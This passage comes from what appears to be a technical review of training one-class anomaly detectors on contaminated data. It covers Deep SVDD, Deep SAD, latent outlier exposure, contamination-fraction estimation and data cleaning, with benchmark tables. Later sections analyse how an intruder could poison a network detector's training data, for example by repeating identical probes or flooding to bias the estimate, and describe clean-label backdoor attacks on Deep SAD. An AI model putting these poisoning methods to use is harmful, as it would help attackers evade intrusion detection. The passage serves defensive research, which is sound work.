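| MNIST | 10% | 88.8 | 86.5 | 91.2 |
| MNIST | 20% | 84.1 | 81.5 | 86.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 92.8 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 89.5 | 76.2 | 78.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 86.3 | 69.3 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 62.0 | 60.9 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 60.8 | 58.6 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 60.3 | 57.0 | 68.5 |

On Fashion-MNIST, 20 per cent contamination lowered Deep SVDD's score by 19.9 points and the kernel detector's by 6.5. The paper describes Deep SAD as the most robust method, which fits its final scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, however, Deep SAD ended 11.5 points below the kernel detector, which used no labels in training.

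The researchers deliberately gave the kernel detector an unfair advantage. They chose its kernel width and ν to maximize the AUC on a tenth of the test set, and let ν go as high as 0.5. Engineers with an unlabeled recording cannot tune a detector this way. The tuning may also help explain why the kernel detector beat Deep SVDD on clean MNIST images here, after losing to it in 2018.

The researchers also ran a kernel one-class SVM, tuned in the same way, on features from an autoencoder. Its AUC on Fashion-MNIST fell only from 91.2 to 88.1, although the autoencoder was trained on the same contaminated images. Learning features from contaminated data may therefore do less harm than training a network to pull all of that data towards one point.

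Anomalies still affect a fixed centre, because the mean output in the first pass includes them. The paper suggests calculating the mean from labeled normal examples alone if there are enough of them.

The researchers ran both versions of Deep SVDD, with ν set to 0.01 and 0.1 for the soft boundary, but reported only the better result, so these experiments don't show whether the soft boundary helps.

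### Training on suspected anomalies

Trimming removes suspected anomalies from the fit. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, use them as examples of what the detector should reject. The user sets an assumed contamination fraction, a. The method then chooses the network weights and a label yᵢ for each training point so as to

minimize Σᵢ [(1 − yᵢ)Lₙ(xᵢ) + yᵢLₐ(xᵢ)]

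subject to yᵢ ∈ {0, 1} for every i, and Σᵢ yᵢ = aℓ.

Lₙ is a loss for normal points and Lₐ is a loss for anomalies. For Deep SVDD, Lₙ is the squared distance from the centre and Lₐ is its inverse.

For each small batch of data, the method ranks the points by Lₙ − Lₐ, labels the top fraction a as anomalies, and updates the network. A soft variant accounts for uncertainty in these labels by giving each loss a weight of one half for the points in the top fraction. After training, the detector scores new points by Lₙ alone, because future anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

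By 2022 Qiu and colleagues no longer considered Deep SVDD competitive and used it only for an illustration. Their main tests used newer detectors, including NTL. NTL learns to transform each example in several ways and scores how well the transformed versions fit the pattern of normal data. The table shows how many points NTL's AUC fell compared with training on clean data. The refinement column gives results when an ensemble of one-class classifiers repeatedly removed suspected anomalies. MVTec contains photographs of industrial products.

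| Data set | Contamination | Untreated | Refinement | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 9.7 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| MVTec | 10% | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| MVTec | 20% | 8.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the assumed outlier fraction in these tests exactly matched the true one. Qiu and colleagues then varied the true and assumed fractions separately on CIFAR-10. When the assumed fraction was wrong by five percentage points, the version with hard labels lost at most 1.4 points of AUC. Both versions always did better than no treatment.

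The hard labels were much less reliable on other data. In surveillance video with 20 per cent contamination, they lowered the AUC from 76.0 with untreated training to 59.6, while soft labels raised it to 79.2. On KDDRev, a variant of the KDD network data, hard labels cut the F-score from 98.4 to 89.1, while soft labels gave 98.6. Qiu and colleagues warn that hard labels risk overfitting when the method labels normal examples as anomalies.

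An intruder could try to cause such mistakes. Suppose the engineers assume 2 per cent contamination, and the network scores the 20 poisoned connections in their recording of 1,000 as more normal than the quarterly backup. The method would then label 20 legitimate connections as anomalies and train the network to push them away, whereas trimming would only have left them out. The tests did not cover this, because their contamination consisted of ordinary anomalies from the same data sets, some with random noise added.

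### Choosing ν without labeled attacks

All these methods need either a fraction from the user or another way to set a threshold. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, proposed choosing both C and the kernel width automatically. They generated artificial outliers spread evenly through a hypersphere. The share of these that a detector accepts estimates the volume of its accepted region, and hence the share of outliers it misses. Settings can then be compared using this estimate and the error on the real training data.

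On contaminated data, this comparison favours boundaries that enclose a tight group of poison, as the combined error of Steinwart and colleagues does.

*Autonomously Determining the Parameters for SVDD with RBF Kernel* also describes a way to set C and the kernel width without user input, but the method relies on the training set coming from one class. Engineers cannot be sure of that with an unchecked recording.

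### Estimating the contamination fraction

Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, estimate the fraction directly from unlabeled data. Their result is a probability distribution, so an engineer can see how uncertain the estimate is. The method has four steps:

1. Run ten different anomaly detectors, including a one-class SVM, and represent each data point by its ten scores.
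2. Group the points by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the scores. The method assumes that each group is entirely normal or entirely anomalous.
3. Rank the groups from most to least anomalous, and estimate the probability that only the first group is anomalous, only the first two, and so on.
4. Combine these probabilities with the sizes of the groups to get a distribution for the contamination fraction.

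The user still has to estimate the probability that the data contains no anomalies and the probability that more than 15 per cent of it is anomalous. Perini and colleagues set both to 1 per cent by default. The method also caps the contamination fraction at about 25 per cent.

They tested it on 20 benchmark data sets and two sets of wind turbine sensor readings in which ice on the blades caused the anomalies. The mean of the estimated distribution differed from the true fraction by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 alternative methods. The distributions also expressed the uncertainty well, since the share of ranges that contained the true fraction was within ten percentage points of the intended share in every case, and usually within five.

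An average error of 2.6 points is good for a method without labels, but it is larger than the contamination in many of the examples considered so far. Using the estimate to set ν also magnifies the error. When s is 0.25, ν has to exceed five times the contamination fraction to keep out a tight, distant group, so an estimate that is 2.6 points too low makes ν 13 points too low. The KDD network data was one of the data sets where Perini and colleagues found the distribution less accurate.

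They recommend using the estimate to set the threshold on the scores, which avoids this multiplication. Even then, the true fraction is the ideal setting only if the detector ranks every anomaly above every normal point. In a quarter of the cases, the estimated fraction gave a better F-score than the true one, because the rankings were imperfect.

### How an intruder could bias the estimate

Perini and colleagues did not test their method against an adversary, but its design suggests ways to raise or lower the estimate. An intruder could lower it by sending many copies of the same connection. Two of the ten detectors score a point by its nearest neighbours, so they would score the copies as ordinary if there were enough of them, as density-weighted SVDD does. Another detector uses histograms, in which repeated values appear common. If enough detectors give the copies low scores, the method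 will put them in a normal group.

The intruder could raise the estimate by sending scattered junk that every detector scores as anomalous. The higher estimate would be correct, since the junk is contamination. But engineers who responded by raising ν would let the detector reject more normal connections, and a separate attack could then go unnoticed among the false alarms.

A flood could even produce an estimate of zero. If the most anomalous group clearly makes up more than 15 per cent of the data, no setting of the model is consistent with the user's answer that such heavy contamination has a probability of only 1 per cent. The algorithm then refits the mixture from different starting points, and if it finds no solution after 100 attempts, it sets the contamination fraction to zero. The intruder could not rely on this, because another starting point might split the flood into smaller groups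 and avoid the zero estimate. But the engineers should treat an estimate of zero as a possible warning sign.

### Cleaning data without a known fraction

Several recent methods try to avoid the fraction. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) clean the data before training any detector. They train an autoencoder and record how similar each point is to its reconstruction over the first few passes through the data. They then remove the points whose histories of similarity values lie in sparse regions.

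Masakuna and colleagues report average gains of 11.2 per cent in F-score and 7.3 per cent in accuracy across eight detectors and ten data sets. In the best case, the method removed all the contamination. Any detector can use the cleaned data, which is a practical advantage over methods that change one detector's objective.

The method still needs a rule for what counts as sparse, and it assumes that anomalies are sparse. Identical probes have identical histories in the autoencoder, so they form a dense point. An intruder could therefore evade the defence by repeating the same probe, even though Masakuna and colleagues include deliberate poisoning among the threats they want to address. The researchers also accept that cleaning may remove rare but useful examples, which could again include the quarterly backup.

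*Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (2025) trains several models on different subsets of the data and removes examples on which their outputs differ. The method assumes that normal examples are alike and anomalies vary. This is reasonable for manufacturing defects, but an intruder can make poisoned examples as uniform as normal traffic. If every subset contains copies of them, the models may well all classify them as normal.

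*Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) also assumes an unknown contamination fraction, but uses a very small set of labeled anomalies and some artificial ones. The real labels add information that the unlabeled data lacks. They would help the engineers most if the intruder's probes resembled a known attack.

*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) reports that studies of contamination also typically consider only levels from 0 to 20 per cent. Contamination from a flood attack can easily exceed 20 per cent.

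### Backdoors

Deep detectors are also open to backdoor attacks. The attacker plants training examples that carry a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, to make the trained detector accept any later anomaly with the same trigger. *BadSAD* (2024) presents a clean-label backdoor attack on Deep SAD, in which the planted examples have correct labels, so checking the labels does not expose them.

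An outlier fraction is badly suited to stopping this. A small trigger barely changes a normal image, so the network will probably still place the image well inside the sphere. The image then doesn't count toward the outlier fraction, and a method that removes or relabels the most distant points will miss it. In a kernel detector, such a point would have a dual weight of zero and no influence on the boundary. But Deep SAD trains on every example, including those near the centre, so the planted images can still affect what the network learns.
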